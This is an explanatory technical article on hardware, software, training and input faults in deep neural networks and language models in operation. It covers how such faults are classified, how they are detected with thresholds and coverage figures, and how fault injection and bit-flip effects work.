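# Faults in deep neural networks during operation: categories, detection and safe handling

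## Faults, errors and failures in a trained network

A deep neural network is a program that computes its answers using numbers set by training, called weights, rather than rules that someone wrote down. A small vision network in a vehicle may have a few million weights, and a large language model, which generates text, has billions or more. The network is organized in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by its weights W, adds a list of offsets b and passes every sum through a simple function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). A common choice of f, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, feed the next layer. During inference, which means running the trained network on a new input, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

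A trained network's weights sit in memory, and a processor carries out the multiplications. A compiler translates the network's description into instructions for that processor, and serving software loads the weights, queues requests and returns answers. Any of these parts can cause a bad answer. So can training that left the network unable to handle some kind of input, or a person who tampers with the weights or the input. The user often cannot tell these cases apart, because each may produce the same wrong label on the same image, but they need very different remedies. For example, reloading the weights repairs a corrupted number in memory but does not fix a gap in the training data.

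### From fault to failure

Computer engineers distinguished faults, errors and failures well before deep networks came into wide use. Papers on language models still cite the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

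A fault is called the "adjudged" cause of an error because every cause has a cause of its own, and one could go on asking why a chip broke and why the factory let it through. In an earlier technical report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain that the notion of a fault exists to stop this regress. The stopping point depends on who is looking, so a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will name different faults for the same broken chip.

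A fault is *dormant* until it produces an error, and *active* once it does. For example, if a memory cell is stuck at 1, the fault is dormant as long as the bit stored there should be 1. When an operator loads a new version of the weights with a 0 in that position, the cell still returns 1, and the fault becomes active. An undetected error is called *latent*.

An invented example shows the whole chain. A network labels camera images "pedestrian" or "clear road" by computing a score for each and choosing the higher. A cosmic ray hits the memory and flips the sign bit of one weight in the last layer, which changes from +0.5 to −0.5. Tahoori (2019), in *Reliable Computing I*, a university lecture course, labels a case of this kind as follows: the ray is the fault, the flipped bit is the error, and a failure occurs when the computation gives an incorrect result. Here the weight multiplies a single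 activation, a, and the product goes into the "pedestrian" score. The product should be 0.5a and is now −0.5a, so the score drops by exactly a. Three images that do contain a pedestrian might then come out like this:

| Image | Activation a | "Clear road" score | "Pedestrian" score, correct weight | "Pedestrian" score, flipped bit | Answer with flipped bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | right |
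| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | right |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | wrong |

The answer changes only when a is larger than the lead that "pedestrian" had over "clear road". If ReLU sets a to zero on most images, the corrupted weight has no effect on them. On images of an empty road, the drop widens the lead of "clear road", which is the right answer. The network could run for a long time before it received an image like the third.

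Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons why an error may never become a failure, and both apply here. First, the system may not need the erroneous part of its state, as on the first image, where the weight multiplies a zero, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure. Second, the system may contain redundancy, including unplanned redundancy such as the comfortable lead on the second image. The effect of a flip on a weight also depends on which bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) describes how a flip in the exponent changes the value drastically, while one in the mantissa changes it only slightly.

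When a cosmic ray corrupts a weight, the error remains after the strike is over, because a program typically loads the weights once and uses them for every later image. The experiments in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reflect this. For weights, the experimenters drew 500 sets of bit flips and ran each set on 1,000 images. For activations, which the next image overwrites, they drew new flips for every image.

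A failure in one system can also become a fault in another, so the statement "the network failed" is incomplete unless the system's boundary is specified. If the network is the system under study, a wrong label is a failure. If the car is the system, the same label is an external fault for the braking software, and the car may or may not fail as a result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) draws the boundary this way for language models that call outside programs, treating the failure of a server that provides a tool as an external fault that the model's side of the connection must handle.

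Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that fault, error and failure have no consistent meaning across standards. The paper adopts a software engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which is nearly the reverse of the order above. Control engineers use different definitions, in which a failure is a permanent loss of function.

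### Why the chain is hard to apply to a network

The definitions all depend on "correct service", which is hard to specify for a trained network because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible camera image. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers such a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications, and shows how much a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open. Someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the network must detect one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. The older framework allows for this, because Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is meant to do rather than against its written specification, which can itself contain a fault. They accept that failures can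 therefore be "subjective and disputable". In ordinary software such disputes concern borderline cases, but with a network they can arise over any unusual image.

The difficulty is greater for language models because people use one model for so many different tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated *operational profile*, meaning the mix of tasks that users bring. Two groups of users can therefore get very different reliability from the same model. A fixed test set has its own mix of tasks, so it cannot establish the reliability that either group will get. For agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools, checking the final answer is not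 enough to identify failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a malformed tool call as an error from which the agent may recover, but an unauthorized disclosure of information as a safety failure whatever the agent's final answer.

A second difficulty, with no close counterpart in conventional programs, is that a network can be wrong even when every line of code is right and the hardware is sound. Burton adapts the chain to this case. A shortcoming in the training data or the design leaves an *insufficiency* in the trained model. When a particular input, the triggering condition, uncovers it, the model gives an erroneous output, and a safety-related failure follows if later processing does not compensate. In the older terms, the gap in the training data is a dormant fault and the triggering input activates it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*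 (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and then has to detect people in winter clothes. The usual methods for safe software, which look for problems such as bad pointers and division by zero, still apply to the programs that train and run the network, but Burton points out that they are poorly suited to finding an insufficiency in the model.

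The adaptation is sound, but it obscures a difference in how faults can be detected. A flipped bit can be found by comparing the weights with the originals, or the output with that of the same network on a healthy machine. Neither comparison would reveal the fault in the summer-trained detector, because its weights are exactly the ones that training produced and a second machine will give the same wrong answer. Its activations are erroneous because they do not match what is on the street, and the computer has no independent way to check that.

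The third difficulty is that everyone expects an accepted network to make mistakes. At the end of 2024 the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, put the right label first on close to 91% of test images, according to Ferreira and colleagues, and those images resembled its training data. Safety engineers therefore set a tolerable rate. Let A be the condition that an input satisfies the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and let G be the condition that the output keeps its guarantee, for example that it reports every pedestrian within 30 metres. Burton's criterion is then

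$$P(G \mid A) \ge AC,$$

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. The probability runs over the inputs of the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. In practice engineers estimate it from a sample. If 40 of 10,000 test inputs violate the guarantee, the measured failure rate is 0.004, and a network that must reach 0.995 passes with 0.996.

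The network therefore goes into service with 40 known wrong answers and an unknown number of others, so a single wrong answer in use does not prove that anything has broken since. The estimate is also fragile because it counts every sampled input equally, while Burton stresses that nobody can fully characterize the real distribution of inputs in a domain as complex as road traffic. An average also hides whether errors are clustered. Misses spread over a day are less dangerous than the same number in consecutive frames of the same pedestrian, so a safety requirement may also limit the number of successive errors.

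### Detection, isolation and recovery

Control engineers, who look after chemical plants, aircraft and other physical processes, divide the handling of faults into stages. *Detection* establishes that a fault is present and when it appeared. *Isolation* then determines what kind of fault it is and where it lies. These are the definitions in IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control. (Computer engineers often use "isolation" for a different step, cutting the faulty part out of service.)

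*Recovery* puts the system into a state without the detected error. Avižienis and colleagues describe several ways to do this in their technical report. Rollback returns the system to a saved state; for the pedestrian network, that would mean reloading a clean copy of the weights and running the image again. Compensation uses redundant information to work out the right value, as when a computer keeps three copies of a weight and takes the majority. Rollforward moves the system to a new state, for instance by discarding the suspect image and continuing with the next one.

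Removing the error is not always enough, because the fault may still be there, and this is where its persistence counts. A *transient* fault, such as a cosmic ray, occurs once. A *permanent* fault, such as a broken connection, stays until someone repairs it, and an *intermittent* fault comes and goes; Tahoori's example is a loose connection. Reloading the weights cures the damage from the ray. With a stuck memory cell, the reloaded weight is wrong again at once. An intermittent fault is the most awkward of these to find, since the part may pass every test in the workshop and misbehave again the next day. By the same standard a gap in the training data is permanent, although it produces errors only on certain inputs. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults together.)

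Detectors usually compare an observed value with the value expected if there were no fault. The difference is called the *residual*, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a *threshold*. In a chemical plant, the expected value comes from equations that describe the process. In a network, it might come from a checksum of the weights taken before deployment, a second computation of the same layer, or the normal range of an activation.

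With a checksum of stored weights the choice of threshold is easy, since the two values should agree exactly and any difference means corruption. Most other residuals are noisy. Suppose that in healthy operation a residual varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a harmful error shifts the whole curve so that it centres on 3. The two curves overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly:

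| Threshold | Healthy results that raise an alarm | Harmful errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. Only a better residual, one that separates the two curves further, reduces both. Even a small false-alarm percentage can produce many alarms. A camera that delivers 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so with a threshold of 2 this detector would raise about 2,500 alarms an hour on a healthy network.

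A *false alarm* is a rejection of an acceptable output. Because the definition depends on the output, a monitor that rejects the answer on the first image has given a false alarm, even though the flipped weight has corrupted the memory. If the alarm is meant to prompt a reload of the weights, however, the same signal is correct and useful. Detectors of errors and detectors of wrong answers therefore need to be scored separately.

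*Coverage* is the share of harmful faults or errors that a method catches; in the table it is 100% minus the last column. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the probability that the technique works given that an error of a certain class has occurred, so a coverage figure means little unless the class is stated. A parity bit, which records whether a stored word contains an odd or even number of ones, catches any single-bit flip in that word but misses double flips, because they cancel out. Its coverage of gaps in the training data is zero, because the stored bits are correct in that case.

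## Sorting faults into categories

Engineers quote coverage for a particular class of faults, so they need a way to divide faults into classes. A good scheme for a network in operation should put every fault in exactly one class. It should also let an observer identify the class from the running system's behavior, because the remedy depends on the class. Researchers have proposed many schemes, and these come reasonably close to meeting the first requirement. The second is much harder to meet because most schemes sort faults by their history, and a wrong answer often looks the same whatever its history.

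### Sorting by origin

The broadest scheme, by Avižienis and colleagues, predates deep learning and classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. A fault arises during development or operation, inside or outside the system's boundary, and from natural or human causes. It affects hardware or software, and it is permanent or transient. The last three viewpoints apply to faults caused by people: whether they meant harm, whether they acted deliberately, and whether the fault was an accident or came from incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations as likely. Many of the others make no sense, since natural faults involve no human intent.

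Five faults of a pedestrian detector would fit in roughly like this:

| Viewpoint | Cosmic ray flips a bit in a weight | Worn memory cell sticks at 1 | Compiler has a bug | Training data has no winter clothes | Attacker feeds in a doctored image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | operation | operation | development | development | operation |
| Boundary | external | internal | internal | internal | external |
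| Cause | natural | natural | human | human | human |
| Dimension | hardware | hardware | software | software, more or less | software |
| Objective | – | – | no harm meant | no harm meant | harm |
| Intent | – | – | mistake | mistake or decision | – |
| Capability | – | – | accident or incompetence | accident or incompetence | – |
| Persistence | transient | permanent | permanent | permanent | transient |
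| Larger group | physical and interaction | physical | development | development | interaction |

The gap in the training data is hard to classify. Data is neither hardware nor a program, but it shapes the weights, which a computer loads much as it loads software. The team may have forgotten about winter, or it may have decided that a second season of filming cost too much. Avižienis and colleagues would count the second case as a deliberate fault without malice, and they note that people often recognize such a decision as a fault only after the system has failed.

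The bottom row shows three larger groups: development faults, physical faults (everything that affects hardware) and interaction faults (everything that reaches the system from outside during use). These groups overlap. The cosmic ray is both a physical and an interaction fault, and a production defect in a chip is both a development and a physical fault. The finer combinations are mutually exclusive and, by construction, close to exhaustive, though others may turn up.

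The scheme is less useful at run time. An engineer can test whether a fault is persistent by repeating the computation to see if the error returns, and can sometimes trace the error to a piece of hardware. Most of the other rows concern what happened earlier or what somebody intended, which no measurement on the running system can reveal. Avižienis and colleagues also acknowledge that independent faults can produce errors that the available detectors cannot distinguish. For example, a cosmic ray and an attacker could each flip the same bit of the same weight, leaving identical contents in memory.

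### Lists built from bug reports

Another approach is to collect faults that developers have reported and group the similar ones. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 artefacts, which were discussions on the question site Stack Overflow and problem reports and code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 149 of these concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 instances, so about 60% of the taxonomy's material comes from 20 conversations that lasted 37 minutes on average. The result has 92 types of fault under five headings:

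- *Model*: the wrong kind of network, or wrong layers within it.
- *Tensors and inputs*: arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format.
- *Training*: poor data, faulty preparation of the data, or unsuitable training settings.
- *GPU usage*: mistakes in using graphics processors, such as a reference to the wrong device.
- *API*: misuse of the functions that a deep-learning framework offers.

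To check the taxonomy, the team divided it into 15 categories and asked another 21 developers which ones they had encountered. At least half of the developers had encountered each of 13 categories. Problems with training data were the most familiar, at 95%, and missing, redundant or wrong layers were the least, at 24%. The team also asked for faults missing from the taxonomy, but the few suggestions were ordinary coding problems, an effect rather than a cause, or faults it already covered. The taxonomy therefore looks fairly complete for faults that arise when building networks.

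The taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues is far from complete for networks in operation, because it mostly covers development faults. They point out that none of its faults involves a change to a network's parameters after training, such as a flipped bit in a weight. They also left out bugs in the frameworks themselves. The categories are also hard to recognize from outside. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes DEFault, a tool that sorts faults into similar categories using measurements it takes during training, such as how the network's loss changes. An operator who receives only the finished weights doesn't have these measurements.

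Researchers also use collections of reported faults to test tools that find or repair faults, but many of these collections are less realistic than they look. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five collections with 490 faults, of which 305 were suitable for analysis. They called a fault realistic if the faulty code, the fix and the training data all matched the original report and the data could plausibly come from a real application. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4%) qualified. In one case, a programmer had asked why a network trained on a file of toxicity data predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. Instead of using that file, the makers of the collection trained the network on the list of correct answers the programmer had quoted, arranged in eight columns. After dropping the conditions on training data for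 faults in array shapes, Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. A tool's score on these collections is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle faults in practice.

### Taxonomies for language models

Language models rely on *attention*, a mechanism that computes how much each part of a text should influence the processing of every other part. Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, tested whether existing categories covered the faults of networks that use attention. Of 555 reported faults, 27.6% fitted the categories of Humbatova and colleagues and 20.4% were general programming errors. The remaining 52% fitted no existing taxonomy, so the team created seven new categories for them. The team also checked 384 faults from older kinds of network, and none belonged in the new categories. The 52% may be too high for attention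 networks in general, since the team found its material by searching for words such as "attention" and "transformer". Even so, the categories of Humbatova and colleagues, which developers had recognized as representative in 2019, missed many faults in the newer architecture. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) has since combined the attention categories with five older ones.

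Jahan and colleagues describe a fault involving the *key-value cache*, where a language model can store intermediate results for text it has already processed to avoid computing them again. In one implementation, the program failed to update the positions of new words when it used this cache. The model then computed the wrong attention weights and produced corrupt output without an error message. The older taxonomies would classify this fault as "model" or "logic error", which is correct but gives an engineer little idea of where to look.

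Some later studies list symptoms and causes separately so they can test how well one predicts the other. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, did this for 705 failures reported by users of three families of open language models. They designed each list to cover every failure without overlapping categories, and two people labelled every failure independently. Their agreement exceeded 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures and incorrect functionality 33.9%, and the rest were hangs and slow performance. Crashes mostly indicated problems in the surrounding infrastructure, such as incompatible software versions. Incorrect functionality was a distinctive sign of defects in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model.

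The high agreement shows that the categories are clear to people who can read the whole bug report, including the developers' later discussion of the cause. An operator who sees only the symptom will find it harder to categorize the fault. Jahan and colleagues derived four rules for inferring an attention fault from its symptoms. When a rule applied, it was right 87% to 93% of the time on the same data used to derive it, but the four rules together covered only 33% of attention-specific faults. Bug reports also favour faults that are easy to notice. In the same data, 63.8% of attention faults caused an immediate, visible error, and faults that nobody noticed are absent.

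*Ekka* (2026) examines silent errors in the software that serves language models. It sorts 70 reported issues by symptom into reduced accuracy, inconsistent output and nonsense, and by cause into four groups, the largest being mistakes in the serving framework. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of software that connects language models to outside tools, mentions another team's taxonomy, which sorts 929 problems in inference engines, the programs that run the models, into 28 root causes.

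The length of such a list depends on what its makers count as part of the system. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted 385 faults in AI agents into 34 types. Infrastructure problems, such as incompatible software packages, accounted for 155 of the faults, and the taxonomy even has a category for misleading documentation. Of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, while others said it lacked categories for errors of meaning and for coordination between agents.

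Sorting faults by location can still leave one fault in two categories. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into six layers, from the service that users see down to the infrastructure, and lists kinds of fault within each. In the top layer, "data faults" include inputs that have drifted away from the training data, and "deployment faults" include an outdated model. A detector that has become less accurate because vehicles on the road have changed belongs under both.

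### The division in safety standards

Safety engineers use fewer, broader classes. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes *random hardware faults*, which occur at unpredictable times as parts wear out or radiation strikes them, from *systematic faults*, which come from a mistake in design or production and cause trouble whenever the same conditions recur. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds *functional insufficiencies*, where a function works as built but is inadequate for its task, as with the summer-trained pedestrian detector. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes several insufficiencies that are common in deep networks. Networks do poorly on data that differs in structure from their training data, small disturbances of the input can change their answers, and they tend to be overconfident.

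Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) argue in *VEDLIoT* that the older division no longer works, because standards such as ISO 26262 assume that software has only systematic faults, whereas deep learning is probabilistic and offers no absolute guarantee of the intended behaviour. They conclude that safety standards must cover the training data, which seems right. Their premise is less convincing, because a detector with fixed weights that misses a person in a winter coat will normally miss that person again when given the same image, as it would with a systematic fault. Chance mainly affects which images the detector receives.

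Attacks do not fit naturally into any of the three classes, and systematic faults can overlap with insufficiencies. Suppose a script that prepares training images has a bug and discards every picture with snow in it. The script has a systematic fault, and the trained network has an insufficiency. That network may behave exactly like one whose makers never filmed in snow. Random hardware faults are easier to separate from the rest, because comparing the machine with a healthy one can expose them.

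### Sorting by input

A monitor placed in front of a network sees inputs and has no access to causes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore take the three larger groups of Avižienis and colleagues (development, physical and interaction faults) and ask which inputs might bring such faults out. They call these inputs *data threats* and define them with three sets:

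- The operational design domain, here the set of inputs that comply with the stated operating conditions.
- The in-distribution domain, the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data.
- The *model scope*, the set of inputs on which this particular network is correct. For a network $f$ it is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) \text{ is correct}\}.$$

An input outside $D_f$ is *out-of-model-scope*. The term is relative to a particular network, because two networks trained on the same images will generally have different scopes. It also differs from "out-of-distribution", since a network may give a correct output for an unfamiliar input and a wrong output for a familiar one.

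The sets define three kinds of threat. For example, a system that finds the runway during landing, the task on which Dario and colleagues test their monitors, might be specified for clear daylight and no bad weather. An image taken in fog violates this operational design domain. An image in clear daylight that looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because of unusual terrain, is an out-of-distribution threat. An in-distribution error occurs when the network misses the runway in an ordinary image much like those it trained on.

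This scheme is tidier than those described so far because every input on which the network fails falls into exactly one of these classes. That is partly because Dario and colleagues adopt the convention that the in-distribution domain lies entirely inside the operational design domain. Real data may not fit this convention. Only about 64% of the training images in their runway collection met the stated conditions, and they removed the others before training.

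However, the scheme is incomplete as a classification of faults. Dario and colleagues concede that most faults have no direct counterpart among inputs, and that some failures come from faults that cannot be represented as inputs at all. In the earlier pedestrian example, the third image was inside the model scope before the weight was flipped and outside it afterwards. The flip changed $f$, and therefore $D_f$, but not the image. The scheme would call this an in-distribution error, along with ordinary learning mistakes and *adversarial* images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the network, even though each of the three needs a different remedy.

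The classes also differ in how observable they are. A system can often check the operating conditions with other sensors, for example by comparing an aircraft's position with the permitted range. It has to estimate statistically whether an input resembles the training data. Deciding whether an input lies in the model scope requires the correct answer, and a system that had the answer would not need the network. Dario and colleagues therefore describe the definition of model scope as purely theoretical, and monitors can only look for signs that an input is out of scope.

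### Is a misclassification a fault?

People disagree about when learned behaviour contains a fault, but the schemes assume that they can agree. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a bug in a machine-learning component as a difference between its existing and its required behaviour. If the requirement is to detect pedestrians, every missed pedestrian reveals a bug. This definition fits ordinary software practice and the idea that every failure has a cause, and it makes it harder for a manufacturer to dismiss a harmful mistake as bad luck. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning rather than a bug, and warns that such statistical errors may make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

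*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues instead that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee a correct classification every time. There is also a practical reason for this view, since engineers look for faults in order to remove them, and a network's scattered mistakes may offer nothing specific to remove. Retraining the network in the earlier example to correct one of its 40 known errors might well introduce another.

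Jahangirova and colleagues take a middle position. They count something as a deep-learning fault if the component is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error during development. This excludes mistakes that would remain after competent work, but someone has to judge what competent work would have achieved.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates a single wrong answer from the rate of wrong answers. Avižienis and colleagues call one wrong output a *service failure*. A *dependability failure* occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A missed pedestrian is a service failure on any view, and a single miss could also be a dependability failure if it is severe enough. But one miss is weak evidence of a fault that someone could find and fix.

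Several misses can be much stronger evidence than one. If the network with 40 errors in 10,000 images processes another 10,000 of the same kind, and the errors are independent, it should make about 40 errors again, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 45 would be unremarkable, but 80 would be strong evidence that something had changed. A pattern in the errors can matter even when the total is normal. If 30 of 40 errors involve people in winter coats, engineers have found a gap that more training data might close. Both checks require the correct answers, which often arrive late or never during operation.

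### Five working categories

No scheme meets all three conditions, but together the schemes suggest a practical division for a running network. It sorts faults by what someone would have to repair, replace or keep away from the network. Hardware and serving software are separate categories because different people repair them and different tests expose them. Learned behaviour covers what the safety standards call insufficiencies, including the scattered mistakes that researchers disagree about. Unsuitable input covers violations of the operational design domain and out-of-distribution inputs.

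A fault can belong to both the learned behaviour and unsuitable input categories. If a detector's stated conditions include winter but its training data does not, and it misses a person in a winter coat, the input was unfamiliar, but the training data should also have included such people. The first description is more useful for designing an input check, and the second for planning the next round of training. If the stated conditions exclude winter, the fault is more clearly one of unsuitable input, because the network was not specified to work there.

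Tampering shares symptoms with every other category, since an attacker can corrupt weights, interfere with the serving software, plant a backdoor during training or craft an input. It has its own category because an attacker can adapt. For instance, an attacker who still has access can corrupt the weights again after engineers reload them.

| Category | Origin | Persistence | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
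| Hardware | Radiation, wear or a production defect in a memory or processor | Transient, intermittent or permanent | Often none; otherwise a crash, or an answer that differs from a healthy machine's |
| Serving software | A bug or wrong setting in the compiler, the serving program or its numerical routines | Permanent until someone corrects it, but sometimes active only under certain loads or settings | A crash, nonsense, inconsistent answers or a small loss of accuracy |
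| Learned behaviour | A gap or flaw in the training data, the network's design or the training process | Permanent until retraining, but active only on some inputs | A wrong answer, often a confident one, that recurs on healthy machines |
| Unsuitable input | Conditions outside the operational design domain, a degraded sensor, or a scene unlike the training data | As long as the conditions last | Unusual input measurements, with more frequent or erratic wrong answers |
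| Deliberate tampering | A person who alters the weights, software, training data or inputs in order to cause harm | From a single input to permanent | Wrong answers that suit the attacker, or any symptom in the rows above |

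## What a hardware error does to a network's output

Hardware faults, the first of the five categories, have several physical causes besides cosmic rays and other particle strikes. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting defects to flaws that the manufacturer's tests missed, weak structures that fail early in service, and gradual wear. Some defects permanently hold a signal at 0 or 1. Others only delay the signal, and the chip computes a wrong result if it arrives too late for the next clock tick. A low supply voltage slows the circuits and a high clock frequency shortens the time between ticks, so a marginal chip may be reliable at one setting and faulty at another.

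The effect depends on which part of the chip is at fault. Memory faults corrupt stored weights and activations. A defective arithmetic unit may give wrong results only for certain numbers. Control logic assigns work to the units and routes their results, so a fault there can leave whole blocks of results wrong or missing.

Memory in data-centre chips usually has an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a word and report two. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out that ECC does not protect against errors that arise during a computation, and that it can miss three or more flips in a word. A wrong result with no error signal is called *silent data corruption*.

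### The arithmetic of a flipped bit

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number E, and 23 mantissa bits that encode a whole number M. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{2^{23}}\right).$$

For a weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit float, the exponent field E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the mantissa field M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 254 (11111110), and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit adds only about 0.00000006.

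*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits, numbered from 0 at the low end. If the result is finite, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The top bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Most weights are that small, so flipping their top bit usually makes them enormous. But a weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined result.

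Networks often use shorter formats to save memory. An 8-bit network typically stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, it stores 0.5 as 50. Flipping one bit changes the stored number by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, depending on the bit, so the weight can move by at most 1.28.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 0.5 after the most damaging flip | 0.5 after a flip of the lowest bit |
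|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| float16 | 1, 5, 10 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | – | −0.78 | 0.51 |

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in running language models and found that integers recovered best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. *BitFlipScope* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that 8-bit storage amplifies a flip because each bit carries more of the value. Both have a point. Over all bit positions, the median change to the weight in the table is about 0.12 for the integer and 0.09 for float16, so a typical flip does slightly more to the integer. But the rare, huge changes do most of the harm, and the integer format rules them out. (The shared scale is often itself a floating-point number, and a flip there would change every weight that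 uses it.)

The top exponent bit also stands out in measurements. Huang and colleagues tested Phi, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, in float16 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was 84% without faults, 62.8% when they flipped that bit, and between 80.5% and 92.9% when they flipped any other bit. Some of these scores are well above the fault-free accuracy, so the individual figures are noisy, but the gap between 62.8% and the other scores is too large for noise to explain.

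### What hides an error and what spreads it

Several common operations remove errors in only one direction. If a sum should be −2 and an error makes it −50, ReLU still outputs zero, but if the error makes it +50, ReLU outputs 50. Max pooling, which vision networks use to shrink an image, keeps the largest of a few neighbouring activations, so it discards a value that has become too small and passes on one that has become too large.

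Normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, limits a large error but can also shrink the correct activations. If four activations all equal 1 and a fault changes the last to 1,000, dividing each by their root mean square, about 500, gives 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 2. This removes the huge value but also most of what the other three activations contributed.

Many networks also have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, so an intact copy of the signal bypasses a corrupted layer. Other errors change the final scores but not which score is highest, so they don't affect the network's choice, as in the pedestrian example.

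Multiplication by weights spreads errors because each activation normally contributes to many sums in the next layer. Convolution, the main operation in many vision networks, applies the same few weights across the whole image, so one bad weight is applied at every position. Errors can also spread through a language model's output, because the model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. One wrong token can therefore change everything after it.

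An error is more likely to fade if it occurs early in the network. Phi has 32 blocks of layers, and Huang and colleagues injected faults into each block in turn while the model answered school science questions. Accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with faults in any of the last three. The difference is small, but the other two models they tested showed the same pattern.

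Within the last block, the most sensitive layer was the one that shortens the list of activations. Faults there cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8% for Phi, and by about ten points for the other two models. Huang and colleagues suggest that narrowing concentrates an error while widening dilutes it. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because they flipped bits in each layer's output, after any narrowing. The layer's position may matter more, since its output joins the residual stream with no further processing in that block.

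### How researchers inject faults

Natural errors are too rare to wait for, so researchers cause them deliberately. A fault-injection campaign starts with a fault-free run as a reference. The experimenter then picks a place, a moment and a set of bits, usually at random, and runs the same input again with that fault. If the output is unchanged, something masked the fault. Otherwise the run may crash or hang, trigger an error signal, or silently give a different output. Experimenters repeat this many times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. For example, if 10 of 1,000 runs end in a silent error, the estimated rate is 1%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. The reference has to be repeatable, so Huang and colleagues made their models always choose the highest-scoring token instead of picking partly at random.

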